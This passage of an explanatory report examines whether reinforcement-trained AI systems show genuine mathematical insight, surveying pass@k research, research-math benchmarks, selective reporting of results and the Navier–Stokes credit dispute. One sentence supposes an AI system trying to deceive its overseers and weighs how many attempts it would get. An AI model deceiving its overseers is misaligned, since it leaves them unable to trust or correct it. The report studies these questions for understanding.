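Critics replied that the base models were partly guessing. Answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if another language model accepted the reasoning as well as the answer. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. But guessing can't be the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest competition problems it had solved, and for five out of six they found at least one with sound reasoning. They saw the same crossover in programming, where a guess has almost no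 chance of passing all the tests.

Other critics suspected that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL, a 2025 project that trained for longer and on more kinds of task, reported new patterns of reasoning but also some loss on pass@k. The small model's late jump from constant failure to complete success in *RL Grokking Recipe* fits that suspicion.

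Experiments from 2026 suggest that both sides are partly right. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how pass@256 can fall while a model is learning. A problem that the model solves once in eight tries already has a pass@256 of almost 100 per cent. More practice on it can't raise that figure, but it makes the model's attempts more alike, and rare solutions to other problems disappear. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, pass@1 rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes yet, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

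*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, eight training attempts will all fail about 92 per cent of the time, and the model can settle on a wrong approach during training before it finds the right one. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by adding a few worked solutions from a teacher for problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could do. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. However, the missing ideas may have come from the teacher.

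None of this shows that a base model lacked an ability. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time will still fail 256 times in a row about one time in 13, so in a large set some of the "newly solvable" problems will have been solvable all along. The evidence for sharpening has a similar weakness. Bangera and Gupta (2026) report in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* that training raised a small model's first-try accuracy on school arithmetic from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent. They argue that the knowledge was already there, because the model could solve 94.5 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts before training. But that figure also rose, to 96.9 per cent, and it was bound to start high with easy problems and so many attempts.

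The two descriptions may not conflict. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), the chance of success falls exponentially as a chain of reasoning gets longer, and training helps by making the existing steps more reliable. For example, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes a 50-step argument about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises that to 95 per cent, the model succeeds about once in 13 attempts, so it can now complete arguments that were out of reach in practice, even though it could already do each step.

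Practice at joining steps also helps. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 30-billion-parameter model got 78.4 per cent right, compared with 58.5 per cent for one that had practised only on single problems. Sun and colleagues had found little gain on combined problems when their model practised the skills separately. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The trained models could handle more numbers and new arrangements of the sums, gains that Park and colleagues say pass@k doesn't reveal. The models still struggled with some lopsided arrangements.

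Most of these models have between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and all the problems had known answers, so "new reasoning" here means new to the model. We can't conclude much from this about whether the largest systems can have ideas that are new to everyone. But if training sharpens models by turning rare successes into reliable ones, an idea that today's system reaches once in 10,000 attempts may come to its successor on the first try. A success that took a huge number of attempts is therefore weak evidence of present quality, but it may be an early warning of what later systems will do reliably.

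### Is enough search simply quality?

Someone might object that search and insight are the same thing. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described a sleepless night when ideas collided until pairs locked together. He thought his unconscious mind tried many combinations and passed only the promising ones to his conscious mind. If human insight is a search that people can't observe in themselves, a machine that runs a huge search in the open may be doing what Poincaré did.

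This could well be right about the process, but thinkers would still differ in how much searching they need. Yue and colleagues point out that picking words at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of attempts. A proof of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of about 10<sup>4,699</sup> possible sequences. Anyone who finds it in a lifetime, or in 5,000 attempts, has skipped nearly all of them. Quality can then mean how much of the search a thinker can skip. For example, the chess program AlphaZero beat a rival that examined roughly a thousand times as many positions per second.

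The objection has more force when it comes to consequences. If an attacker can quickly check each attempt to break a bank's cipher, the harm from a successful attack is the same whether it took an insight or a very large computer. But few plans for acting in the world can be checked this way, and nobody can try most of them 5,000 times and throw away the failures. A system trying to deceive its overseers might get only one attempt, so a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would be of little use to it.

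## How do tests on unpublished and unsolved mathematics work?

A test of mathematical insight needs problems whose solutions the AI system has not seen and a reliable way to check its answers. It is hard to have both. Answers to solved problems are easy to check, but they may have leaked, and existing ideas may be enough to reach them. Using unsolved problems rules out leaked answers, though experts may then need days to check a claimed proof. The tests from 2024 to 2026 balance these two needs in different ways.

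### Unpublished problems with known answers

The simplest design is a set of hard questions that mathematicians write and keep private. The original part of FrontierMath has several hundred unpublished problems in four tiers, from undergraduate material to research-level mathematics in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI. Each has a definite answer, such as a number, so a program can check a model's response against it. None of the first models tested, which included OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved even 2 per cent of the problems, according to the commentary site downes.ca. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement of its new flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 98 per cent on Tier 4. That is OpenAI's own figure, and the company also paid for the original problems. If the figure is right, Tier 4 can no longer measure improvement in the best models.

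A newer collection stopped being a useful test within five months. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) gathered 100 questions from 49 mathematicians, most of them at a three-day workshop in May. Contributors started from published research but went beyond what a paper would print, for example by working out a long case that the paper leaves out. Each question needed a single answer that nobody could realistically guess, and its main difficulty could not be computation. Contributors could enter a question only if at most three of five leading models got it right. Two language models compared the answers with the contributor's own.

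| Date in 2026 | Models or versions tested | Attempts per question | Best score out of 100 | Still unsolved by any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 10 | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| 22 May | 3 | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| 2 June | 2 | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| 28 September | 9 | 1 | 91 | 1 |

These rounds differ in more than the models tested. GPT-5.5 had the best score in both May rounds, and its rise from 44 to 75 per cent came mostly from having 20 attempts, since only 52 per cent of its individual attempts in the second round were right. Some of the difference between 44 and 52 per cent may come from the entry rule, because a question was more likely to be included if the models happened to fail it on their single try. Scores also depend on tools. In September, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions with a code interpreter but 68 without one, when it used up its budget on repeated web searches. No model solved four of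 the September questions, but weaker models with 20 attempts had already solved two of those four in May.

Stump and colleagues conclude that exercises based on public research have reached their limit for testing the best models but can still distinguish among the others. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for instance, solved only 41 questions in September. A high score shows that a model can apply a wide range of published theory to unfamiliar cases. Any idea the model needs to solve a question is at most P-creative in Boden's terms, because the person who wrote the question had it first.

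Both collections also contained many mistakes, which AI systems helped to find. Stump and colleagues report that Epoch AI revised 135 of 350 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12 (42 per cent in all) after an AI-assisted review. After reviewing their own questions, Stump and colleagues revised 12 and deleted three. Contributors later corrected four more answers, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. A correct solution counts as a failure when the stored answer is wrong, so some early scores probably understated what the models could do.

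### Unpublished lemmas from live research

Questions written for a test may differ from those that come up in research. Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist, said in February 2026 that language models had become quite good at made-up problems, but that he had seen no plausible example of one producing a "genuinely new idea" (The Indian Express, *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, 2026). He and 10 other mathematicians started First Proof that month.

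*First Proof* (2026) sets ten questions from its authors' unpublished research. Most are lemmas, the smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to larger ones. The authors posted encrypted answers, gave the public a week to try the questions, and then released the key. They chose to test only the last stage of research, after someone has chosen the question and the framework.

The first batch had no formal grading. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in the organisers' own trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently offered proofs of all ten statements, but only two were correct. OpenAI disclosed that for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts by its model, as judged by people. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the organisers found some of the public's solutions nearly impossible to check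 and could not always tell how much a person had guided the AI.

An attempt at the seventh problem by Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, shows how hard checking can be. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that Aletheia drafts, checks and corrects a proof in a loop, and searches the web to verify the theorems it uses. It produced two versions of an answer, one valid and one not, which *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used to test an automatic checker. The invalid version contains a proof with a well-hidden error, followed by a second proof that relies on the first. The problem also assumes a convention that specialists take for granted but that does not hold in general. Before the test, the researchers removed the second proof and wrote the convention into the text, because the checker might otherwise have objected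 to something other than the hidden error.

For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran every test themselves. As *First Proof Second Batch* describes, they asked for problems that needed a non-standard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages. Contributors agreed not to enter their problems into AI systems except through a service that retained no data. They used that service to try the problems on leading models, and the organisers dropped two problems that followed quickly from published results. Four AI systems then each had a single run of up to 24 hours with no human input. At least two expert referees judged each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or had only errors that any specialist could fix without a second review.

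Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. The best system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

Before the tests, the contributors also wrote down what was new in their proofs and how hard the problems had been. These statements give a rough idea of how many people and how much time each problem needs, and nobody could adjust them to fit the results. Richard Schwartz's problem was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that had been open for almost 50 years when he settled it, after four years of on-and-off work. He expected a good graduate student who knew his published proof to solve the variant fairly quickly, and wrote that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed". Three systems solved it, all by translating his published proof. Without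 his statement, a reader could easily have mistaken their proofs for independent solutions of a 50-year-old problem.

Another problem, about an equation for heat flow with random noise, had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks and needed the right mix of expertise. One system solved it with a different approach, which impressed the referees and is the best evidence in the batch of a new idea. But no system made substantial progress on a metric geometry problem that had taken Larry Guth about two weeks at a third of his working time. How long a problem had taken people was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it.

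The third batch, in October 2026, allowed proofs of up to 12 pages and introduced negative marks. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a system got 0 if it declined to answer. If a wrong proof loses as many points as a correct one gains, a system should submit a proof only when it thinks the proof is more likely right than wrong. It therefore has to judge its own work, and making many attempts cannot replace that judgment.

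A score of 0.5 or more counted as correct. On that measure, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports nine correct answers for ProofCouncil, seven for GPT-6 Astra, four for MerLean, three for Siege and none for Humanize. All but Astra are harnesses, programs that call one or more models repeatedly and check their work. Siege, from Anthropic, declined five problems and got three of the other five right. MerLean could call GPT-6 Astra, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), but did worse than Astra alone, so a harness can lower a model's score as well as raise it.

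First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and Astra's cost $36. The difference is about $930 for each extra problem ProofCouncil solved. First Proof also reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each got two more problems right than in June. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches, because the problems and the scoring both changed. Ten problems are also too few to show a trend. A system with a steady 80 per cent success rate would get nine or more right in about 38 per cent of batches, and seven or fewer in about 32 per cent.

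Success in First Proof is good evidence that a system did not copy a finished proof. It is weaker evidence that the system had a new idea, as Schwartz's problem shows. Poor citations also make it harder to trace where an idea came from. Referees judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions in October gave adequate credit to earlier work.

### Unsolved problems that a computer can check

For some unsolved problems, a computer can check a proposed answer in moments. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) built HorizonMath from 113 problems that can be checked this way, including ten already solved ones used for calibration. Many require an exact formula for a quantity known only as a decimal. Others require a construction that beats the best published one, or an object that nobody has found.

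A formula has to match the known value to as many as 20 digits, while the prompt shows at most five. A wrong formula that happened to fit the first five digits would have about a one in 10<sup>15</sup> chance of matching the other 15, so a match is strong evidence that the formula is correct, but not a proof. A language model also rejects answers that break the rules, for example by calculating the decimal value instead of giving a formula. It rejected 50 rule-breaking answers from one version of GPT-5.6 Sol that had all passed the numerical check.

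Most models scored below 10 per cent. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, solved 13 problems, or 11.5 per cent, but seven of those were calibration problems, so it solved six of the 103 unsolved problems, about 6 per cent. GPT-5.4 Pro had found three of the same six results, and only OpenAI models solved any unsolved problems. Wang and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, so current systems may score higher.

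A problem may be unsolved simply because nobody has tried very hard to solve it. For example, a 2024 paper on spinors, objects used in physics, left one integral, about 1.77425, without an exact formula. GPT-5.4 Pro found that it equals Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits, and its derivation uses long-established identities.

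Wang and colleagues had rated that problem as probably solvable with known techniques. But three of the six results were on problems rated one level higher, which they expected to need significant new insights. Either GPT-5.6 Sol had those insights or the ratings were too high, and Wang and colleagues describe the ratings as only a guide.

According to *About FrontierMath* (Epoch AI, 2026), the Open Problems collection uses similar automatic checks, and mathematicians rank how significant each solution would be. Models get four runs at each problem, and a mathematician has to confirm a solution before it enters the main score.

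Some important problems need a proof, which Lean can check but a simple program cannot. Paul Erdős's problems had already become an informal test for AI, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes. But Epoch AI had earlier pointed out that scattered successes were hard to interpret, because it was often unclear how hard people had tried to solve the problems or whether the problems mattered. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, therefore fixed the list of problems and the budget in advance. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were open in August 2026, based on their interest and difficulty. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean.

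Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, one of five AI systems in the first evaluation, solved two problems, a score of 3 per cent. Yet Epoch AI (2026), which keeps a running list of solutions from any source, human or AI, reports that 17 of the 68 problems have been solved since they were selected. The official score therefore shows what one $300 attempt can achieve, and does not mean that AI cannot solve the other problems.

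As of 29 October 2026, all 17 solutions were more recent than the published training cutoff of any model Epoch AI had tested, but later models may well have been trained on them. A fair test of those models would have to leave out the solved problems. Among the designs here, a Lean-checked solution to one of the remaining problems would be the strongest sign of insight, though someone would still have to find out how much effort people had put into that problem.

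### Randomly sampled conjectures

Selective reporting means publishing successes and leaving out failures. Suppose a company tries its AI system on 1,000 open problems, with a 1 per cent chance of solving each. It can expect about ten solutions, and if it announces only those, the public won't know about the roughly 990 failures. Even reporting every attempt may mislead if the company chose the problems because they suited its system.

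To interpret a count of solved problems, readers need to know how many the model tried. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000, so OpenAI was claiming at least some success on about 9 per cent. OpenAI says that 63 per cent of the 372 are full solutions, or about 6 per cent of the problems tried. That is still a remarkable number of results, but the rate is far below the 45 per cent given in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Only ten of the solutions came with their prompts. Although 42 per cent had a complete proof in Lean, nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

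Random sampling avoids selection bias by leaving the choice of problems to chance. Researchers define a population of problems, draw a random sample before they know how any model will do, and report every outcome. The success rate in the sample estimates the rate in the whole population, with a calculable margin of error.

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, applied this method to OpenConjecture, a collection of conjectures from mathematics papers posted online since February 2026. Language models filtered out conjectures that did not seem to be open, leaving 1,924. The researchers drew 200 papers at random and took one random conjecture from each, so that papers with dozens of conjectures would not dominate. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the unresolved ones, with the first attempts to build on, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried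 those that were still unresolved.

The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, so they offered an answer to 62.5 per cent of the conjectures, with a sampling error of about 7 percentage points either way. The median cost of an attempt was between 41 cents and $1.71. A fresh copy of the model that wrote each answer then reviewed it, and 84 per cent passed, or about 105 of the 125. No expert checked the answers, and a model may well miss the same mistakes when it reviews as when it writes, so the share that are correct could be a good deal lower.

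Many of the answers also needed little insight. By the models' own ratings, about 60 per cent of the accepted counterexamples from the first two rounds were ones that a specialist would routinely try. Some exploited careless wording, for instance by using a graph with a single point, which the authors had probably never meant to include. Later papers had already settled nine of the conjectures that the models proved, and the first model could search the web. The six counterexamples from the last round were more interesting, and the reviewing model judged that five of them involved a non-obvious change to known ingredients. But in 340 of 410 responses across all three rounds, the models introduced no definition of their own, so they showed little sign of the kind of step that Galois took.

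Random sampling gives an unbiased success rate, but its meaning depends on the population of problems sampled. Authors often include conjectures in their papers that nobody has seriously attempted, including some they expect to be settled soon. A rate of around 60 per cent here is therefore compatible with 3 per cent on the Erdős problems that Bloom picked for difficulty. To measure insight, researchers could combine the two approaches by sampling at random from problems that good mathematicians are known to have spent years on.

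### Problems made to order

Researchers can also generate problems instead of collecting them. ALPS, the test by Xie, Ye and Zhang in which a budget twenty times larger barely helped, uses generated problems that need a tailor-made structure, which a model cannot look up because the problems are new. But a new structure may not be useful for anything else, so solving such a problem would not show that the idea matters to mathematicians.

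*TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) takes 300 results from leading conferences in theoretical computer science, removes the proofs and asks models to supply them. Hiding the intermediate lemmas too can make a task harder, and it offers a way to measure the value of an idea. If a model succeeds with a certain lemma and fails without it, the lemma probably contains the step that the model could not find alone. However, the original proofs are public, so a model may have seen them in training.

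Scores ranged from 30 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 71 per cent for a Google harness. A language model with access to the published proof checks the solutions, and it agrees with human experts over 90 per cent of the time. If it wrongly accepted 10 per cent of incorrect solutions and wrongly rejected 10 per cent of correct ones, a score of 30 per cent would correspond to a true rate of 25 per cent, and a score of 71 per cent would correspond to a true rate of 76 per cent.

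The designs compare as follows:

| Test | Can the answer have leaked? | Does success need a new idea? | Who or what judges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–4 | Possibly; the answers exist but are unpublished | No | A program compares answers |
| Benchmarks in Leipzig | Possibly; the source research is public | No | Language models compare answers |
| First Proof | Unlikely for the proof itself, but a close relative may be public | Sometimes | Expert referees, from the second batch on |
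| HorizonMath | Not while the problem is unsolved | Sometimes; people may hardly have tried | A program, with a language model to enforce the rules |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Not until someone publishes a solution | Probably, since an expert chose the problems for difficulty | Lean |
| OpenConjecture | Yes, for conjectures that later papers settled | Rarely | A fresh copy of the model that answered |
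| ALPS | Unlikely, because the problems are newly generated | Yes, but the idea may have no wider use | Automatic checking |
| TCS-Bench | Yes; the proofs are public | Rarely, unless the key lemmas are hidden | A language model with the published proof |

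## How can a borrowed idea pass for a new one?

An AI system can borrow the key idea of a proof without having seen the finished proof. The idea may be in an old paper, in test files the developer holds, in the prompt, or in a conversation someone else had with the same company's models. Without provenance, a record of where each idea came from, an idea borrowed from any of these sources can look like insight.

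### Solutions that were already in print

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. In fact, the model had found published papers that already contained the solutions. Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that he marks a problem as open when he doesn't personally know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and Weil deleted the post.

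The search itself was useful. A few days earlier, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck had correctly described a similar find, a 20-year-old solution to problem 339 that Bloom's site had missed. The later error was to describe finding an existing solution as solving the problem.

A proof without a citation is harder to classify. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for problem 281, and a reader of Bloom's site later noticed that the result follows from two old theorems, one of which Erdős himself had helped prove in 1936. The problem was therefore easier than its "open" label suggested. The model's proof took a different route, though, so the older solution doesn't show that the model borrowed anything.

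Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, and other volunteers keep a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. They use separate categories for proofs with no known predecessor, proofs whose predecessor turned up later, and existing solutions that AI found in the literature. An entry may have to move to another category when someone finds an old paper, and most failed attempts are never listed.

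Borrowing is also hard to spot when a model describes an existing method in new words. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi gave 50 AI-generated research documents to 13 experts and told them to look for plagiarism, which ordinary reviewers are not told to do. The experts judged that 24 per cent of the documents either paraphrased an existing paper, with a method that matched it step by step, or borrowed significantly from earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the source papers' authors to confirm the matches, which reduces the risk that the experts saw plagiarism only because they were told to look for it.

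An earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues found that reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. Gupta and Pruthi's result suggests that some of that apparent novelty may come from reviewers not knowing the earlier work the ideas were borrowed from. But their sample was only 50 documents. If it was random, the true share could be anywhere from about 14 to 37 per cent.

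Automatic detectors did poorly when Gupta and Pruthi tested them on ideas that a language model had deliberately plagiarised. Ordinary plagiarism software looks for shared wording, which a paraphrase removes. Other detectors search for related papers and ask a language model to compare them with the new text, but the comparison can't help if the search misses the source. This can happen when the new text describes the same method in different terms.

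### When the developer has the test

The FrontierMath benchmark shows how a developer can get access to a test's problems without the public knowing. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent on it, far above any earlier model. Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions, but not a holdout set. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

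When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 per cent. That score doesn't prove that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because the public model was not the one OpenAI had tested, it may have used less computing power, and the set of problems had changed. But a developer that has the answers can gain an advantage even if it keeps its promise not to train on them, for example by choosing the version of a model or prompt that scores best.

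A holdout set helps detect leaked answers, because a model that has benefited from them should do worse on problems its developer hasn't seen. But a small holdout set can only reveal a large effect. With 50 problems and a true success rate of 25 per cent, chance alone can move the score by about 12 percentage points in either direction.

### When the prompt supplies the step

A person can give away an idea without stating it. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck and colleagues, 2025) describes how the physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro to find the hidden symmetries of an equation about black holes. He already knew the answer from his own recent work. The model failed at first. Lupsasca then gave it an easier version without the black hole's curved space. The model solved that, and then solved the original problem.

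The warm-up gave the model clues about what kind of answer to expect and which method might reach it, though not the answer itself. If Lupsasca had reported only the final question and answer, readers would have credited the model with both steps. Lupsasca's account also includes the failure, so readers can compare what the model did with and without the warm-up.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, gave a similar account after he announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He says Anthropic's model Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. His account divides the credit more clearly than most announcements do, but it relies on his own memory of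 a long collaboration.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

All of these routes except the leaked test file come up in a dispute about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. Two of the four accepted answers are that blowup never happens without an outside force, and the other two are that it can happen under a smooth one. Mathematicians often study the Navier–Stokes equations alongside the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, the internal friction that tends to calm a flow.

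Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach behind the September 2026 results to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most people in the field used computers to simulate a possible blowup and then proved that the errors were too small to matter. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa instead worked by hand, building an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, and combining them into a single solution that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations. The combined force was not smooth, even though the force on each layer was, so the method did not meet the prize problem's requirements.

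Tristan Buckmaster of New York University set out to make the force smooth with Alpöge, who was working in a personal capacity. They used several language models, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Progress was slow for most of a year, but by 22 August 2026 they had a Lean-checked proof that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. Buckmaster announced it on 7 September. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) quotes a statement in which he wrote that he and Alpöge had not started the programme, nor had a language model, and credited its basic idea to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

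About 12 hours later, OpenAI announced that its agents had proved blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations themselves, also with a smooth force. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the work began after the company's researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They decided to try a new internal model on all the open ones. They gave the four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

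Nearly 100 agents first settled a version of the Euler problem with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. The staff also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started.

Buckmaster suspected that this was no coincidence. Few people were trying to use a smooth outside force, and he doubted that a model would settle on that route within days of reading the problem. He asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on, or had access to, the Codex sessions that contained all of his and Alpöge's drafts. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but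 that the company did not answer when he asked again about training. He added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his and Alpöge's data and that he was "not accusing anyone of anything".

Buckmaster made direct allegations about OpenAI's conduct. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports his claim that Bubeck wanted to leave Alpöge off a paper because Alpöge works for a competitor. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*.

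OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release. It said it had accessed no specific user data, but could not rule out, "while unlikely", that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. The next day, in a stronger statement that Smithsonian Magazine reproduces, it told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training.

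Those two months include August, when the pair made their main advance, so the denial, if accurate, covers their most valuable drafts. But it leaves out the earlier months of the project and mentions only Buckmaster's prompts. Whether OpenAI could have trained on the rest depends partly on which accounts the pair used. By default, OpenAI trains on conversations from individual accounts unless the user opts out, but not from business accounts, according to Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme*. Outsiders can't check any of this without seeing the training data.

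The choice of a smooth outside force is weak evidence that private drafts leaked, because OpenAI had assigned agents to all four versions of the problem, and two of those allow a force. The layered method is not good evidence of a leak either, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published it, including a more advanced version in 2024, and agents that could read a copy of the internet could have found it.

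The rumour is better documented. In a post on X that Mills quotes, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was curious whether its own could do the same. Such a rumour can be useful even if it contains no mathematics. A rival that hears someone has solved a problem learns that a solution is within reach, and so has more reason to spend millions of dollars looking for one.

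People also disagree about how much OpenAI's proof draws on the published method. Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted teams "relied heavily" on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI says that its proofs differ significantly from those of Buckmaster and Alpöge. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* explains part of the disagreement. OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different means, according to Bubeck, but its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. García Bastida's *Murcia mathematician behind one of the Millennium Prize problems* reports that OpenAI's announcement at first left out Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and that the company later amended it to acknowledge them.

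Some mathematicians could already see where the method might lead. Quomodocumque's *Finite-time blowup*, a blog post written after Buckmaster's announcement and before OpenAI's, reports Tao's view that the method seemed close, in principle, to showing blowup for Navier–Stokes, though it would take a lot of computing and checking of details. Córdoba told RTVE that "the method is ours", but that someone still had to work out the right scenario. He added that AI does in hours what took him and Martínez-Zoroa a year, and that he was not in a position to judge the dispute. On this evidence, people came up with the central idea, and the AI systems did the difficult work of making it fit the prize problem.

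The outside force led to a separate argument about whether the problem had really been solved. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the problem's official description, confirmed that OpenAI's result answers it. But many experts think of the problem as having no outside force, and Scientific American reported that some might regard the solution as a loophole.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a proof of blowup with no outside force, which Understanding AI describes as a stronger result than OpenAI's. The proof does not use the layered method, but it too follows a strategy that people already had. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that it takes one of the approaches experts had expected. Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its shape at ever smaller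 scales, and then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

These were the main claims and their status in late November 2026:

| Claim | Who made it | Source of the main idea | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler blowup with a smooth force | Buckmaster and Alpöge, September | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Lean accepts the proof; OpenAI concedes priority |
| Navier–Stokes blowup with a smooth force | OpenAI, September | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine | Lean accepts the proof; a preprint disputes that the Lean version matches the written one |
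| Euler blowup with no force | OpenAI, September; Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, November | Unclear | The November proof has a readable version and a Lean version |
| Navier–Stokes blowup with no force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, November | A strategy that experts expected, according to Tao | A Lean version exists, but on 25 November the authors had yet to release a numerical certificate that the proof needs |
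| Private Codex drafts helped OpenAI | Buckmaster raised the possibility | Not applicable | OpenAI denies it for Buckmaster's last two months of prompts; no outsider has settled the rest |

Martínez-Zoroa told García Bastida that mathematicians should give more credit for intermediate steps, because a group with enough resources can take an idea from another project, complete the last steps and get the recognition. Giving all the credit to the last step also distorts measurements of AI, because a system that finishes other people's research programmes will look as original as one that starts its own.

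### What the usual safeguards can and can't do

Test organisers can seal their problems, as First Proof did. But a company that runs its own model on a problem must see the problem, so the seal depends on the company keeping its word. Sealing also does little for a famous open problem, because nobody has an answer to hide and the valuable secret is the partial progress of whoever is closest to one.

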